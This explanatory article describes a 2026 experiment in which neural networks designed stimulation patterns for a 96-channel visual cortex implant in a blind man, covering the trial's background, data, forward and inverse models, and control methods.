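# The 2026 test of an AI-controlled visual cortex implant in a blind 27-year-old man

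## What is a visual cortex implant, and why are its effects hard to control?

A visual cortex implant, or cortical visual prosthesis, passes small electric currents into the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. It is meant to give blind people a rudimentary form of sight. Researchers have been testing such implants since the 1960s, but they are still experimental. Alfaro, Soo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The unexpected sight* that no cortical visual prosthesis was yet available for clinical use.

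The effects of a visual cortex implant are hard to control in large part because nobody can reliably predict what a given current will make a person see. In August 2026 the journal *Neuron* published an experiment that tried to address this by having a neural network (a computer program that learns from examples) choose the currents for a 96-channel implant in a blind 27-year-old man. Stimulating one electrode does not simply produce one reliable "pixel", according to *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant*, a statement from UCSB Computer Science, part of one of the three universities behind the work.

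### From the eye to the cortex

In normal sight, the retina, a layer of cells at the back of the eye, converts light into neural signals. The optic nerve carries these signals to the brain, which turns them into an image (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). Damage anywhere along this path can cause blindness, and its location matters for treatment. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in retinitis pigmentosa and age-related macular degeneration, the light-sensitive cells die but other retinal cells may survive, so an implant inside the eye can stimulate those instead. In end-stage glaucoma or after an optic nerve injury, the fibres that should carry the signal to the brain have died, so a retinal implant doesn't help.

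A cortical implant acts past the damaged part of the visual pathway, so it could suit most people who lose their sight during life, except those whose blindness comes from injury to the cortex itself, according to *Advances in neuroprostheses*. It does not suit people born blind. Eduardo Fernández of Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, says in Neuroscience News' *AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings “Two-Way” Artificial Vision Closer to Reality* that their visual cortex never developed the ability to process sight and took on other functions, such as language.

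The current produces a phosphene, which is a spot, flash or shape of light that a person perceives without any light entering the eye. Rubbing closed eyes also produces phosphenes, through pressure. Where the phosphene appears depends on where the electrode sits, because the visual cortex contains a map of the visual field in which neighbouring patches of cortex handle neighbouring parts of the scene. The implant relies on this map. A camera films the scene, a computer picks the electrodes at the matching places, and the phosphenes together form a picture made of dots. Even the hoped-for picture is crude. According to Laws, the team behind one current American implant compares it to looking at the world through the holes of a colander.

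### Electrodes on the surface and electrodes inside

According to *Development of visual Neuroprostheses*, the German neurosurgeon Otfrid Foerster noted in 1929 that patients under local anaesthetic saw points of light when he stimulated the exposed back of the brain. The first serious implant came four decades later. *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex* (Brindley and Lewin, 1968) describes a 52-year-old blind patient with an array of radio receivers wired to electrodes on the rear tip of the right half of the brain. A radio signal to one receiver usually produced a single, very small spot of white light at a constant position in the left half of the visual field, though some electrodes produced several spots.

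In *Phosphenes produced by electrical stimulation of human occipital cortex*, Dobelle and Mladejovsky (1974) stimulated conscious volunteers who were having brain surgery for other reasons. They found that changing the electrode size or stimulus settings did little to alter the sensation, an early hint that experimenters had little control over it. Still, the dot-picture idea worked on a very small scale. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes a prototype that used six surface electrodes to lay out braille letters, which its user read with 73–85% accuracy. Problems with Dobelle's implants also included system failures, infections and seizures, according to *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness*.

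Surface electrodes need milliampere currents (thousandths of an ampere) to produce a phosphene, and they have to be millimetres wide to carry that much current without splitting the water in the tissue (Hayashida, Kameda and colleagues, 2022, *Multichannel stimulation module as a tool for animal studies*). Each one therefore affects a large volume of cortex. One milliampere through one electrode is of little concern, but the same current through dozens of electrodes at once could injure tissue or provoke abnormal activity.

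Electrodes that penetrate the cortex sit much closer to the neurons and need far less current than electrodes on its surface. In *Feasibility of a visual prosthesis for the blind* (1996), Schmidt, Bak and colleagues placed 38 fine electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 22 years, and 34 of them produced phosphenes. Many of the electrodes broke early, and the team could do very little testing of patterns.

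The Utah array is a sturdier version of the same approach. It is a ten-by-ten grid of needle electrodes, each 1.5 mm long and 0.4 mm from the next, and it usually has 96 working channels. By comparison, the electrodes on Orion, a modern surface implant, are 3 mm apart. The Utah array's needles can both deliver current and record the electrical activity of the neurons around them, which matters a great deal for control.

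### The 2021 study

*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman who had perceived no light for 16 years because of damage to her optic nerves. Surgeons placed one Utah array in her visual cortex and removed it six months later, without complications.

Like many blind people, she already saw spontaneous phosphenes, and just after the operation one appeared every five to ten seconds. It took her two months of almost daily sessions to reliably distinguish these from the phosphenes caused by electrical stimulation. The team then mixed 1,000 real stimulations with 500 shams. She reported a phosphene on 947 of the real ones and 23 of the shams, which is good reason to trust her later reports.

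The usual stimulation was a train of 50 brief pulses over a sixth of a second. The threshold was the current at which she reported a phosphene on half of the trials. Of the 96 electrodes, 88 produced phosphenes, with a mean threshold of 66.8 μA (microamperes, or millionths of an ampere) and a standard deviation of 36.5 μA. Individual thresholds ranged from 7 to 128 μA, but 128 μA was the highest current tested, so the eight electrodes that produced no phosphenes may have needed more.

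Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues wrote in *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses*, a commentary on the study, that electrodes inside the cortex need less than a tenth of the current that surface electrodes need. Fernández and colleagues wrote that the current was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which seems too high as an average, because one milliampere is about 15 times the mean threshold and five milliamperes is about 75 times.

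Thresholds fell when several electrodes were used together. The mean threshold for groups of four neighbouring electrodes was 48.0 μA, 28% lower than for single electrodes. But if each of the four carried 48 μA, as the method implies, the group delivered 192 μA in total, nearly three times the single-electrode mean.

When the stimulator activated up to 16 electrodes at once, its maximum, the woman saw lines and some letters, including i, L, C, V and O. She told pairs of letters apart correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing between two known letters is much easier than reading, and the team could not produce the whole alphabet.

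### Same current, different result

One recording from the study shows the control problem. The team stimulated electrode 28 ten times, once every two seconds, with the same 78 μA current. The woman saw nothing the first six times and a phosphene the last four.

Some misses are normal near threshold, since the threshold is by definition a current that fails half the time. The order of the hits is odd, though, because four hits scattered at random over ten trials would all fall at the end only once in 210 runs. The team picked this run as an illustration, so that figure is weak evidence, but the recording also indicates that the cortex's response changed. Although the current stayed the same, Beauchamp and colleagues describe a small rise in neural activity on the early trials and a larger one on the later trials, when she saw something.

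The state of the cortex just before stimulation may be one reason the implant's effects are hard to control. *Toward a personalized closed-loop stimulation of the visual cortex* (Grani, Soto-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in rats, and others using magnetic stimulation in sighted people, in which the effect of a stimulus depended on its timing relative to the brain's ongoing rhythms. Nobody had yet tested this with electrodes inside the human cortex.

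A rise in activity also doesn't guarantee that a person will see something. In the 2021 study, about a quarter of the stimulations that raised activity around the electrodes produced no reported phosphene.

### Why electrodes are not pixels

Unlike pixels on a screen, phosphenes shift position and affect one another. The woman's phosphenes all lay near the centre of her visual field, as the position of the array predicted, but their arrangement within that small region did not match that of the electrodes. Stimulating the electrodes of one column in turn did not produce a line of spots.

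The effects were even harder to control when the team stimulated several electrodes together. With two electrodes, she saw one larger phosphene 76.4% of the time and two separate ones 23.6% of the time. Once, stimulating two separate groups of electrodes, seven in all, unexpectedly made her see a capital L, but many patterns that should have looked like letters did not.

Beauchamp and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why the effects of stimulation are hard to control. Current can excite nerve fibres that pass by the electrode, shifting activity elsewhere. It can excite neurons that suppress their neighbours. A blind person also has no visual reference for holding the eyes still, and phosphenes move with the eyes, which makes any map built from the person's reports less precise. But eye movements cannot easily explain the phosphenes' unpredictable shapes, because these arise within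 a single stimulation.

Stimulating electrodes one after another avoids some of the merging. When the gap was more than a quarter of a second, the woman saw two phosphenes 90% of the time, even from adjacent electrodes. Researchers using surface implants have traced whole letters this way. But tracing a shape takes time, and a moving object will have changed position before the shape is complete.

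### Calibration by hand

Implant operators have to find out what each electrode does, traditionally by asking the user. In the 2021 study, the team started at 1 μA and, if the woman saw nothing, doubled the current until she did. They then repeatedly halved the range between the last two values to find the lowest current she could detect. They included trials with no current to guard against guessing. Testing all 96 electrodes took 20 to 30 minutes.

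That is tolerable for one array, but Grani and colleagues cite an estimate that reading and getting around would require at least 625 electrodes, which would take two to just over three hours at the same pace. The results also go out of date because thresholds change. In the 2021 study, the mean threshold rose from 64.8 to 80.4 μA over the last four months. The paper gives the increase as 19.4%, but it is 24% of the starting value.

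Testing every combination of electrodes this way would be impossible. An array of 96 electrodes has 4,560 possible pairs, and testing each pair once at a single current would take about five hours at one trial every four seconds. There are more than 600 quadrillion ways to choose 16 electrodes from the 96, even without counting the different currents each electrode could carry.

### Open and closed loops

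Most visual implants are open-loop, meaning they turn a camera image into a stimulation pattern (which electrodes to use and how much current to send through each) and deliver it without measuring how the neurons respond. A closed-loop system records the neural activity and uses it to adjust the stimulation.

Grani and colleagues outline a loop for finding thresholds. The device sends a weak current, records for up to a second, and checks the recording for a signature of perception. If there is none, it raises the current by a fixed step and tries again. The user does not have to respond. In their example from one electrode, the curve relating current to perception was practically the same whether it was based on neural signals or the volunteer's reports. One electrode is limited evidence, but a later study from the same laboratory, with two blind volunteers, also found that recorded activity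 could accurately predict what they perceived.

In practice, the stimulation current contaminates the recording and can overload the amplifiers, and continuous signal processing drains the battery of a device that should last all day. A threshold loop also adjusts only one number at a time. To shape activity across a whole array, a controller needs to predict the evoked response before it sends the current. The evoked response is the activity that the electrodes record after a stimulation pattern.

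## Who took part, and how was the experiment run?

The participant was a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight after a traumatic brain injury. According to UCSB Computer Science, he received his implant in 2024 at Hospital IMED Elche in Spain. The study's preprint (a version released before journal publication), *Deep Learning–Based Control of Electrically Evoked Activity in Human Visual Cortex* (2025), identifies the implant as a 96-channel Utah array, the type that the 2021 study also used. Surgeons removed it after six months, as planned, according to DeepTech's *仿生眼迎来AI时刻* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

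The researchers had only those six months to collect examples, train the network on them and test the result on the same man. The array has since been removed, so nobody can repeat the measurements.

The universities have released little else about him. In their statements, they don't specify which part of his visual pathway the injury damaged or how long he had been blind. The location of the damage would be useful to know because cortical implants don't suit people with an injured visual cortex. The cortex around his electrodes must have worked to some extent, since stimulating it made him see phosphenes, but this doesn't establish where the damage was.

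He was at least the third volunteer to receive an array from the Elche group. The first was the 57-year-old woman in the 2021 study, and another was a 65-year-old man who had lost his sight when the blood supply to both optic nerves failed. Alfaro and colleagues describe the 65-year-old's operation, and the 27-year-old's was probably similar. The team looked for a spot where magnetic pulses through the skull reliably produced phosphenes and no major blood vessels were in the way. The surgeons opened a small window in the skull, drove the array into the cortex with an air-powered inserter, and fixed its external connector to the skull with six 5 mm titanium screws.

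### The feasibility trial

The experiment was part of "a broader feasibility trial" in Spain, according to UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026). A feasibility trial tests whether an approach is workable and safe enough to justify a larger study. These trials have few participants and usually can't show that a treatment helps patients in general.

Volunteers should not expect to benefit from the trial either. Alfaro and colleagues write that they explicitly told the 65-year-old and his family that they expected no short-term or long-term benefit for him. He then unexpectedly recovered some natural sight. In an article about his case, Miguel Hernández University stressed that the trial was "designed to explore, not to cure".

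The trial is very probably CORTIVIS, which has the number NCT02983370 on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register of clinical studies. This is an inference, because neither the American university's statements nor the two abstracts give a number. Both earlier volunteers took part under NCT02983370, and the trial's register entry, Miguel Hernández University's *Development of a Cortical Visual Neuroprosthesis for the Blind*, matches what is public about the 27-year-old in its hospital, laboratory, contact (Eduardo Fernández) and participation period of up to six months.

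The entry lists five planned participants in a single group. All of them get the implant, and everyone involved knows this. There is no control group, so different ways of stimulating can only be compared within the same person. The main measures include how well participants recognise letters, everyday objects and complex stimulation patterns, and how many of them have significant adverse events. The trial started in October 2019. According to the latest version of the entry, from spring 2026, Miguel Hernández University was still recruiting and expected to finish the main data collection in December 2027.

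Participants must be between 18 and 70, in excellent general health, and severely impaired in both eyes. They must also have had at least 12 years of useful vision, which rules out people born blind. If the 27-year-old enrolled under these rules, he had useful vision for at least 12 years. It is less clear how he meets the rule excluding people with a history of seizures or "any other neurological disorder", since a traumatic brain injury can cause either. But the same entry lists brain injury among the causes of blindness that a cortical implant might one day address.

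A second possible registration is UC Santa Barbara's NCT06117332, with Michael Beyeler, an associate professor of computer science there, as principal investigator. The trial-tracking site Syfrah (2023) lists the study's two sites as Santa Barbara and Miguel Hernández University, and gives "Utah array (Cortivis)" as a name for the device. The study began in October 2023, the year before the man's operation. Its stated purpose is basic science, and its researchers want to compare how stimulation strategies affect the shape of phosphenes and how well people tell patterns apart. The surgery could have fallen under the Spanish registration and some of the experiments under the American one, but the universities' statements don't make this clear.

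### The three teams

The published article, *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* (2026), has three joint first authors, each from a different team. Fabrizio Grani works at Miguel Hernández University, Jacob Granley at UC Santa Barbara, and Pehuén Moure at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which belongs to both ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich. The teams' supervisors on the project were Fernández in Elche, Beyeler in Santa Barbara and Shih-Chii Liu in Zurich.

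The Elche team provided the volunteer, the clinical trial and the laboratory for the experiments. It also had years of practice in stimulating and recording through the same array. Grani was also the first author of the 2022 proposal for closed-loop threshold-finding.

Beyeler's group, the Bionic Vision Lab, wanted to try its computational approach on an existing implant, and some of its members travelled to Spain in 2024 to do so. A five-year, $2 million grant that Beyeler won from the US National Institutes of Health in 2022 supported the research behind the approach. The two groups already knew each other and had released a paper together in March 2024. *Beyond Sight* (Granley, Pogoncheff and colleagues, 2024) compares activity in the visual cortex of a blind person who has an implant to the internal workings of neural networks that process images.

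The Zurich team's exact role is less clear. UC Santa Barbara credits "Beyeler and his colleagues" with training the network. Those colleagues could well include Moure and Liu, and a university's press office has a reason to put its own staff first. Moure is listed among the first authors, which suggests a large contribution.

### One trial, step by step

In the laboratory, a "trial" also means a single round of stimulation. The universities have described the order of events in each round but not the exact timings or pulse settings. *Cortical Dynamics of Phosphene Perception* (2025) provides some of those details for the 57-year-old woman, which give an idea of what such a session is like.

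A round begins with the array recording baseline activity, which is the activity of the neurons around the electrodes just before stimulation. The network receives this recording along with the stimulation pattern. Without the recording, it could not account for cases like the woman's electrode 28, where the same current worked only some of the time.

Next, the equipment sends the stimulation pattern. In the woman's sessions, this was the usual short train of pulses. The current in each pulse flowed one way and then the other, which keeps charge from building up in the tissue. Alfaro and colleagues used the same pulse rate and number of pulses with the 65-year-old, so the 27-year-old may well have received something similar.

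The array then records the evoked response. Researchers have to remove traces of the stimulation current from this recording before they can use it. Antonio Lozano, a researcher in the Elche group, discussed this difficulty in Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time* (2025), a set of expert comments on the group's earlier work with two blind volunteers.

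The network learned from the response to each individual stimulation. Neuroscientists often average the responses to many repetitions of the same stimulus to reduce noise, but here averaging would have removed useful information. If the cortex responds strongly in one state and weakly in another, averaging hides the link between the baseline and the response.

Finally, the man reported whether he had seen a phosphene, and in some experiments he also described its shape, size, brightness and colour. The woman answered similarly. She marked the position of each phosphene on a drawing tablet with a raised point at the centre that she could find by touch.

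In one of the woman's tests, the researchers guarded against guessing by mixing a blank in with eight currents from 20 to 160 μA. They gave each of the nine settings ten times in random order, and about half of the 90 rounds produced a phosphene. The universities' statements don't make clear whether the 27-year-old also received blanks. This matters more for the claims about his perception than for the network's predictions of neural activity, which don't depend on his answers.

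To test the AI, the researchers added a step between the baseline recording and the stimulation. They specified the evoked response they wanted, and the software chose a stimulation pattern to produce it.

### The data

According to DeepTech, the researchers recorded responses to 5,818 random stimulations and 484 structured multi-electrode stimulations on 26 experimental days over about four months, a total of 6,302, or about 242 per day. The total is consistent with Beyeler (2025), who wrote on Bluesky that the team had gathered more than 6,000 stimulation-response pairs over four months. DeepTech gives no separate count of the rounds that tested the AI-designed patterns.

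The two earlier volunteers worked with the researchers five days a week, for three to four hours a day. If the 27-year-old kept a similar schedule, the 26 days were less than a third of his days in the laboratory over those four months, and the rest would have gone to other experiments. Spreading the recordings out was useful because the cortex's responses drift from day to day, so a network trained on only one week's data might have failed the next week.

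The researchers used random patterns to teach the network what stimulation does, so the patterns did not need to look like anything. If two neighbouring electrodes had always been switched on together, the network could have learned the pair's effect, but not how much each electrode contributed or whether their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. Random choices break up such pairings. They also help separate the effect of the current from the effect of the man getting tired, which could be mixed up if weak currents always came early in a session and strong ones late.

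Random sampling also tests patterns that an experimenter might never think to try, but it can test only a small fraction of those possible. Even 5,818 stimulations would be barely enough to try each pair of electrodes once at a single current. The network therefore had to generalise from a tiny sample to patterns it had never seen. This can work if the cortex follows regularities, for example if neighbouring electrodes tend to have similar effects, but it would fail if every combination had an unrelated effect.

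DeepTech doesn't explain how the other 484 stimulations were structured. The word suggests that the researchers chose the electrodes deliberately, for instance in neighbouring groups. A working prosthesis would need such arrangements to draw lines and edges, and random selection rarely produces them, so it makes sense to include some in the data.

### From preprint to journal

The researchers released the preprint in September 2025, and Beyeler announced it on Bluesky on the 27th. *Neuron* published the article online on 7 August 2026, with the same title but a changed abstract.

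In the preprint, the researchers presented the work mainly as engineering, describing an automated method for controlling a visual prosthesis and ending with the hope of better implants for a range of clinical uses. In the published article, they put more weight on what the experiment shows about the brain. They now say implants are difficult to control because the cortex's responses are nonlinear (doubling the current does not simply double the effect) and depend on its state at the time. They also call the implant "bidirectional" because it both stimulates and records.

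The main addition to the new abstract is the finding that the achievable responses lie on a "low-dimensional manifold" of cortical activity. The activity of nearby neurons tends to rise and fall together, so the patterns that actually occur across the 96 channels are only a small part of those that would be possible if each channel varied independently. The researchers found that stimulation could produce patterns within that part. Beyeler had already written in September 2025 that control broke down as the target moved further from the brain's natural patterns.

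The wording of the results also changed slightly. The later abstract drops "significantly" from the claim that both AI methods "significantly outperformed" conventional methods. It also says the recorded activity predicted the man's perceptions "substantially better" than the stimulation settings did, where the earlier abstract said only "better". Neither abstract gives figures for these differences.

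## How did the AI choose the stimulation?

The researchers first trained a neural network, the forward model, to predict how the man's cortex would respond to a given stimulation pattern. They then built two controllers to find a pattern that should produce the response they wanted. A gradient-based optimizer searches slowly for a good pattern, while an inverse network outputs one almost immediately.

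### The forward model

The forward model predicts the evoked response, f(s, b), from the stimulation pattern, s, and the baseline activity, b. The stimulation pattern is written as a list of currents, with a zero for every electrode that stays off.

According to DeepTech, the network has about 1.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. To train such a network, software usually feeds it the pattern and baseline from one recorded trial, compares its prediction with the response the array recorded, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The software goes through all the individual trials this way many times.

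A much simpler model, with one coefficient for the effect of each electrode on each channel, would need 9,216 coefficients, plus another 9,216 for the baseline. The network is about 65 times larger. It also has more parameters than there are numbers in the 6,302 recorded responses, which contain about 605,000 if each response consists of one value per channel. Such a network can memorise its examples and then fail on new ones, so researchers normally test it on trials kept out of the training. This team could also run a harder test by sending the patterns designed with the network into the man's cortex and recording what happened.

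Beyeler wrote that including the baseline "drastically improved predictions across sessions" and made the model robust to changes from day to day. The cortex's excitability rises and falls within fractions of a second, and a baseline recorded just before the pulses may show whether it is high or low. The baseline could also give the network a reference level for each day, because the signals change slowly over days and weeks. The phrase "across sessions" suggests that accounting for the slow changes helped, but it is unclear how much the network gained from information about the fast ones.

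### The control problem

With a forward model in hand, choosing the stimulation becomes an optimisation problem. If r* is the response that the researchers want, the controller has to find the pattern s that makes

d( f(s, b), r* )

as small as possible. Here d is some measure of the distance between two responses, such as the sum of the squared differences over all channels. The search has to respect limits on the current. No electrode may exceed a set maximum, and there may be a limit on the total as well, to protect the tissue and save power.

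This is the general form of such problems. Neither of the study's two abstracts gives the formula that the team used, and it is unclear whether that formula included a penalty for high currents. The finding that AI-designed patterns needed less current could therefore mean that the researchers had asked the software to limit current, or that the savings were a by-product of better aim.

The target r* is a pattern of neural activity, not an image. The controller can aim for a certain amount of activity on each channel, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the man will see a particular shape.

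### An example with two electrodes

Some invented numbers show why it helps to choose all the currents together. Suppose two electrodes carry the currents x and y, and the array records two responses, A near the first electrode and B near the second. Each electrode mainly excites the neurons around it but also has a small effect on those near the other one:

A = 0.5x + 0.1y

B = 0.1x + 0.5y

The target is A = 13 and B = 17. An operator who considers each electrode alone would set x to 26 and y to 34, because half of 26 is 13 and half of 34 is 17. But each electrode also adds to the other's response, so A is 16.4 and B is 19.6, which are 26% and 15% too high. This is roughly the weakness of the conventional way of choosing the currents, which Beyeler calls a "1-to-1 mapping".

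Solving the two equations gives x = 20 and y = 30. These currents hit the target exactly and total 50 instead of 60.

Suppose that baseline activity adds 3 to each response. The electrodes then have to supply only 10 and 14, which takes currents of 15 and 25. A controller that ignored the baseline would still send 20 and 30, and the responses would overshoot to 16 and 20.

| Method | Currents (x, y) | Total current | Response (A, B) |
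|---|---|---|---|
| Each electrode considered alone | 26, 34 | 60 | 16.4, 19.6 |
| Both solved together | 20, 30 | 50 | 13, 17 |
| Solved together, baseline adds 3 | 15, 25 | 40 | 13, 17 |

These two electrodes can't produce some targets. For A = 13 and B = 1, the equations give x = 26.7 and y = −3.3, but an electrode's current can't be below zero. The closest the electrodes can get is about A = 12.7 and B = 2.5, with a current of 25.4 through the first and none through the second. They can't produce strong activity in one place and almost none right beside it. Limits like this may be part of the reason control broke down in the experiment when the target was far from the brain's natural patterns.

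### Why the cortex is harder than the example

The real cortex violates three assumptions in equations like these: that doubling a current doubles its effect, that the effects of two electrodes add up, and that baseline activity is a fixed extra amount. If the assumptions held, the team could measure the coefficients and solve for the currents with standard algebra instead of deep learning.

In *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation*, van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues (2024) built a computer simulation of cortical phosphenes from published measurements. The simulator subtracts a fixed threshold from each current and treats any negative result as zero. If the threshold were 20 μA, a current of 15 μA would have no effect, and doubling a current from 30 to 60 μA would quadruple the effective current, from 10 to 40 μA. The simulator also subtracts an amount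 that depends on recent stimulation, because neurons respond less strongly for a while after they have been active. The same current can therefore have a weaker effect the second time.

Electrodes also interact. Two currents that are each too weak to make a neuron fire may together make it fire where they overlap, which would fit the 2021 finding that each electrode in a group of four needed less current than an electrode working alone. But a second electrode adds nothing if the first already makes a neuron fire as fast as it can, and a current that excites neurons that suppress others can reduce the activity around them.

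The baseline may both add to the response and change how strongly the cortex reacts to a current. In the two-electrode example, the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 would then vary from moment to moment.

A neural network can learn thresholds, ceilings and interactions without anyone writing equations for them, provided that the training data contain enough examples.

In *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024) instead avoided the interactions. They placed macaque and rat retinas, outside the body, on an array of 512 electrodes set 60 μm apart. They stimulated through each electrode alone, at 40 different currents, and recorded how often each cell fired. This gave them a dictionary of up to 20,480 stimuli with known effects.

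To reproduce an image, the software repeatedly picked the dictionary entry that most reduced the remaining error, with intervals as short as a tenth of a millisecond. It skipped cells it had just stimulated, since these are briefly harder to excite. The approach relies on the brain pooling visual signals over tens of milliseconds, which should blend many separate pulses into one impression.

Picking dictionary entries one at a time reproduced test images more accurately than a fixed mapping from brightness to current. A near-optimal choice of entries would have improved the result by less than 10%. The gap to an ideal device that could make every cell fire at will was more than 40%, so the main limit was what single electrodes can do. Most of these comparisons were calculated from the dictionary. In a direct test on rat retina, with pulses 3 milliseconds apart, the recorded responses gave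 similar images.

Shah and colleagues suggested adding calibrated multi-electrode patterns to the dictionary. The 2026 team's forward model covers such patterns from the start. Rapid alternation would probably also be harder in the cortex, where producing a phosphene usually takes a train of pulses and active neurons excite or suppress others.

### The gradient-based optimizer

The optimizer starts from some stimulation pattern and keeps changing the currents, using the forward model to predict the result each time, until the prediction is as close to the target as it can get. It chooses each change using the gradient, a list of slopes, one per electrode. Each slope gives the change in the error for a small increase in that electrode's current. The software lowers the current where the slope is positive and raises it where the slope is negative, making bigger changes for steeper slopes.

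In the two-electrode example, the search might start from currents of 26 and 34. The responses are then 3.4 and 2.6 too high, so the squared error is 18.3. The slopes of the error are 3.92 for x and 3.28 for y. Subtracting them from the currents gives 22.1 and 30.7, and the error falls to 1.6. A second step gives 20.9 and 29.9, and further steps approach 20 and 30.

The search works much like training, except that it changes the stimulation pattern instead of the network's parameters, which now stay fixed. The intermediate patterns exist only in the computer, and the man's cortex receives only the final one.

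The method needs a forward model whose slopes the software can calculate. Neural networks meet this condition, and van der Grinten and colleagues chose functions for their simulator that meet it too. The search can still stall if an electrode's current is far below the threshold for any effect, because the slope there may be zero even when a much larger current would help. It can also get stuck at a pattern that no small change improves, even though a very different pattern would be better. Engineers often deal with this by starting from several different patterns and keeping the best result.

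DeepTech reports that the optimizer took about 10 to 20 seconds per target and was the more accurate of the two controllers.

### The inverse network

The optimizer takes 10 to 20 seconds to find a pattern, which is too slow for a device that has to follow a camera. A camera that records 30 images a second would produce 300 to 600 in that time. The researchers therefore trained an inverse network, which takes the desired response and outputs a stimulation pattern directly. According to DeepTech, the network takes about 50 microseconds per pattern, 200,000 to 400,000 times faster than the optimizer, but is slightly less accurate.

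The two-electrode example has an exact equivalent. Rearranging its equations gives

x = (0.5A − 0.1B) / 0.24

y = (0.5B − 0.1A) / 0.24

and putting in 13 and 17 yields 20 and 30 without any search. For the cortex, nobody can write down such a formula, so the inverse network has to learn an approximation to one.

Beyeler describes both controllers as ways of inverting the forward model. This suggests that the team trained the inverse network much as Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, had trained one for simulated retinal implants. In their method, the inverse network proposes a stimulus for a target, and a forward model with fixed parameters predicts the outcome. The software then adjusts the inverse network to bring the outcome closer to the target. If g stands for the inverse network, and the notation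 follows the cortical case, training looks for the parameters of g that minimise the average of

d( f( g(r*, b), b ), r* )

over a large set of targets and baselines.

When the network is trained through the forward model, its score depends on the predicted response, so any pattern of currents that produces the target response will do. Training directly on the recordings, with the response as the input and the currents as the correct answer, goes wrong when different patterns lead to the same response. Suppose that 40 μA through either of two electrodes produces the target. A network trained to match the recorded currents would tend towards the average, 20 μA through each, which may be below threshold and produce nothing.

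The loss of accuracy is unsurprising because the optimizer works on one target at a time, while the inverse network has to use the same parameters for every target.

A camera-driven implant wouldn't need all of this speed. In the 2021 study, one train of pulses lasted a sixth of a second, so at most six patterns could follow one another each second, even without time to record the baseline. The network's 50 microseconds add almost nothing to that. A small wearable processor might well be slower than the laboratory's computer, but it could be much slower and still keep up. Granley and colleagues report that their much larger retinal network needed less than 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, well within the 33 milliseconds between camera images.

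Both controllers depend on the accuracy of the forward model. If the model is wrong about some unusual combination of currents, a search for the best prediction may pick that combination because of the mistake. Granley and colleagues warned that an inverse network might learn to exploit such errors and produce stimuli that don't work in real patients. They added that an unconventional stimulus could have adverse effects, although most devices have built-in stimulation limits. A simulation that uses the same forward model cannot reveal these errors, so the tests in the man's cortex were essential.

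### Was the loop closed?

In the title of its statement, UCSB Computer Science says that AI "closed the loop" on a vision implant. This is true in the sense that the array's recordings influence what it sends next, but all the adaptation described so far happens before the pulses. The software reads the baseline, chooses a pattern and delivers all of it, without adjusting it partway through if the response is too strong.

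Engineers call this feedforward control. Feedback control measures the result and adjusts for the error. In the two-electrode example, suppose currents of 20 and 30 produced responses of 14 and 17, so that A was 1 too high. A feedback controller would use that error to change the next currents to about 17.9 and 30.4. A controller that uses only the baseline would send 20 and 30 again whenever the baseline was the same, repeating the error. Retraining the forward model on the new recordings could fix this, but the universities don't mention doing this during the tests.

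The threshold-finding loop that Grani and colleagues proposed in 2022 uses feedback, because it checks each response before setting the next current. Correcting a response during the pulses would be harder. At 50 pulses in a sixth of a second, a new pulse comes every 3.3 milliseconds. An inverse network could compute a new pattern in that time, but when the stimulation current overloads the amplifiers, signal processing cannot recover the neural activity. Grani and colleagues suggest leaving out the data recorded during stimulation.

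The inverse network is fast enough to use a fresh baseline every time, but the optimizer needed 10 to 20 seconds to calculate a pattern. Grani and colleagues put the cortex's ongoing rhythm at around 10 cycles a second, so a baseline recorded before that calculation would be 100 to 200 cycles old when the pulses began. The optimizer therefore can't have tailored a pattern to the cortex's state just before stimulation, unless the team had prepared patterns in advance for different baselines. It could still have allowed for slower changes, such as day-to-day drift. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* says in its preprint that both methods adapted the stimulation to "resting state data", but the abstract doesn't say how recent those data were.

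Another way to use the baseline is to keep the stimulation pattern fixed and choose when to deliver it. Grani and colleagues outlined a method that records one second of activity, isolates the rhythms between 4 and 15 cycles a second, predicts how they will continue, and stimulates when they reach a favourable phase. In a test on signals from a blind volunteer, the prediction was accurate to within 20 degrees of a cycle, or less than 6 milliseconds for a rhythm of 10 cycles a second. But the favourable phase recurs only about every 100 milliseconds, which would limit the device to about ten stimulations a second. A controller that adjusts the currents to the brain's present state can stimulate without waiting for that phase.

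Public statements tend to leave these differences unclear. Miguel Hernández University wrote that the implant in the Elche group's 2025 study could "record and adapt to the brain's responses in real time". That description would fit either a device that reads the cortex before each stimulus or one that corrects its errors afterwards.

### From simulated patients to a real cortex

The method grew out of work on retinal implants, which have traditionally set the current through each electrode according to the brightness of the matching part of the image. *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes how researchers replaced this fixed rule with a trained network. The software trains the network using a simulator in place of a patient. The simulator computes the phosphenes that the currents would produce, and the network learns to make them resemble the image.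 Granley and Beyeler, who were on the 2026 team, published an early version for the retina in 2022.

A simulator has to match the person who will use the implant, because people's phosphenes differ widely. In 2023, Granley and colleagues used a retinal simulator with 13 adjustable settings per patient, including the size and elongation of the phosphenes and the position of the implant. They trained an inverse network with 45 million parameters to choose currents, pulse rates and pulse lengths for 225 electrodes, with handwritten digits as the target images. When the network had the patient's correct settings, a separate program recognised 95.6% of the digits from the simulated phosphenes, compared with 51% under the traditional brightness rule.

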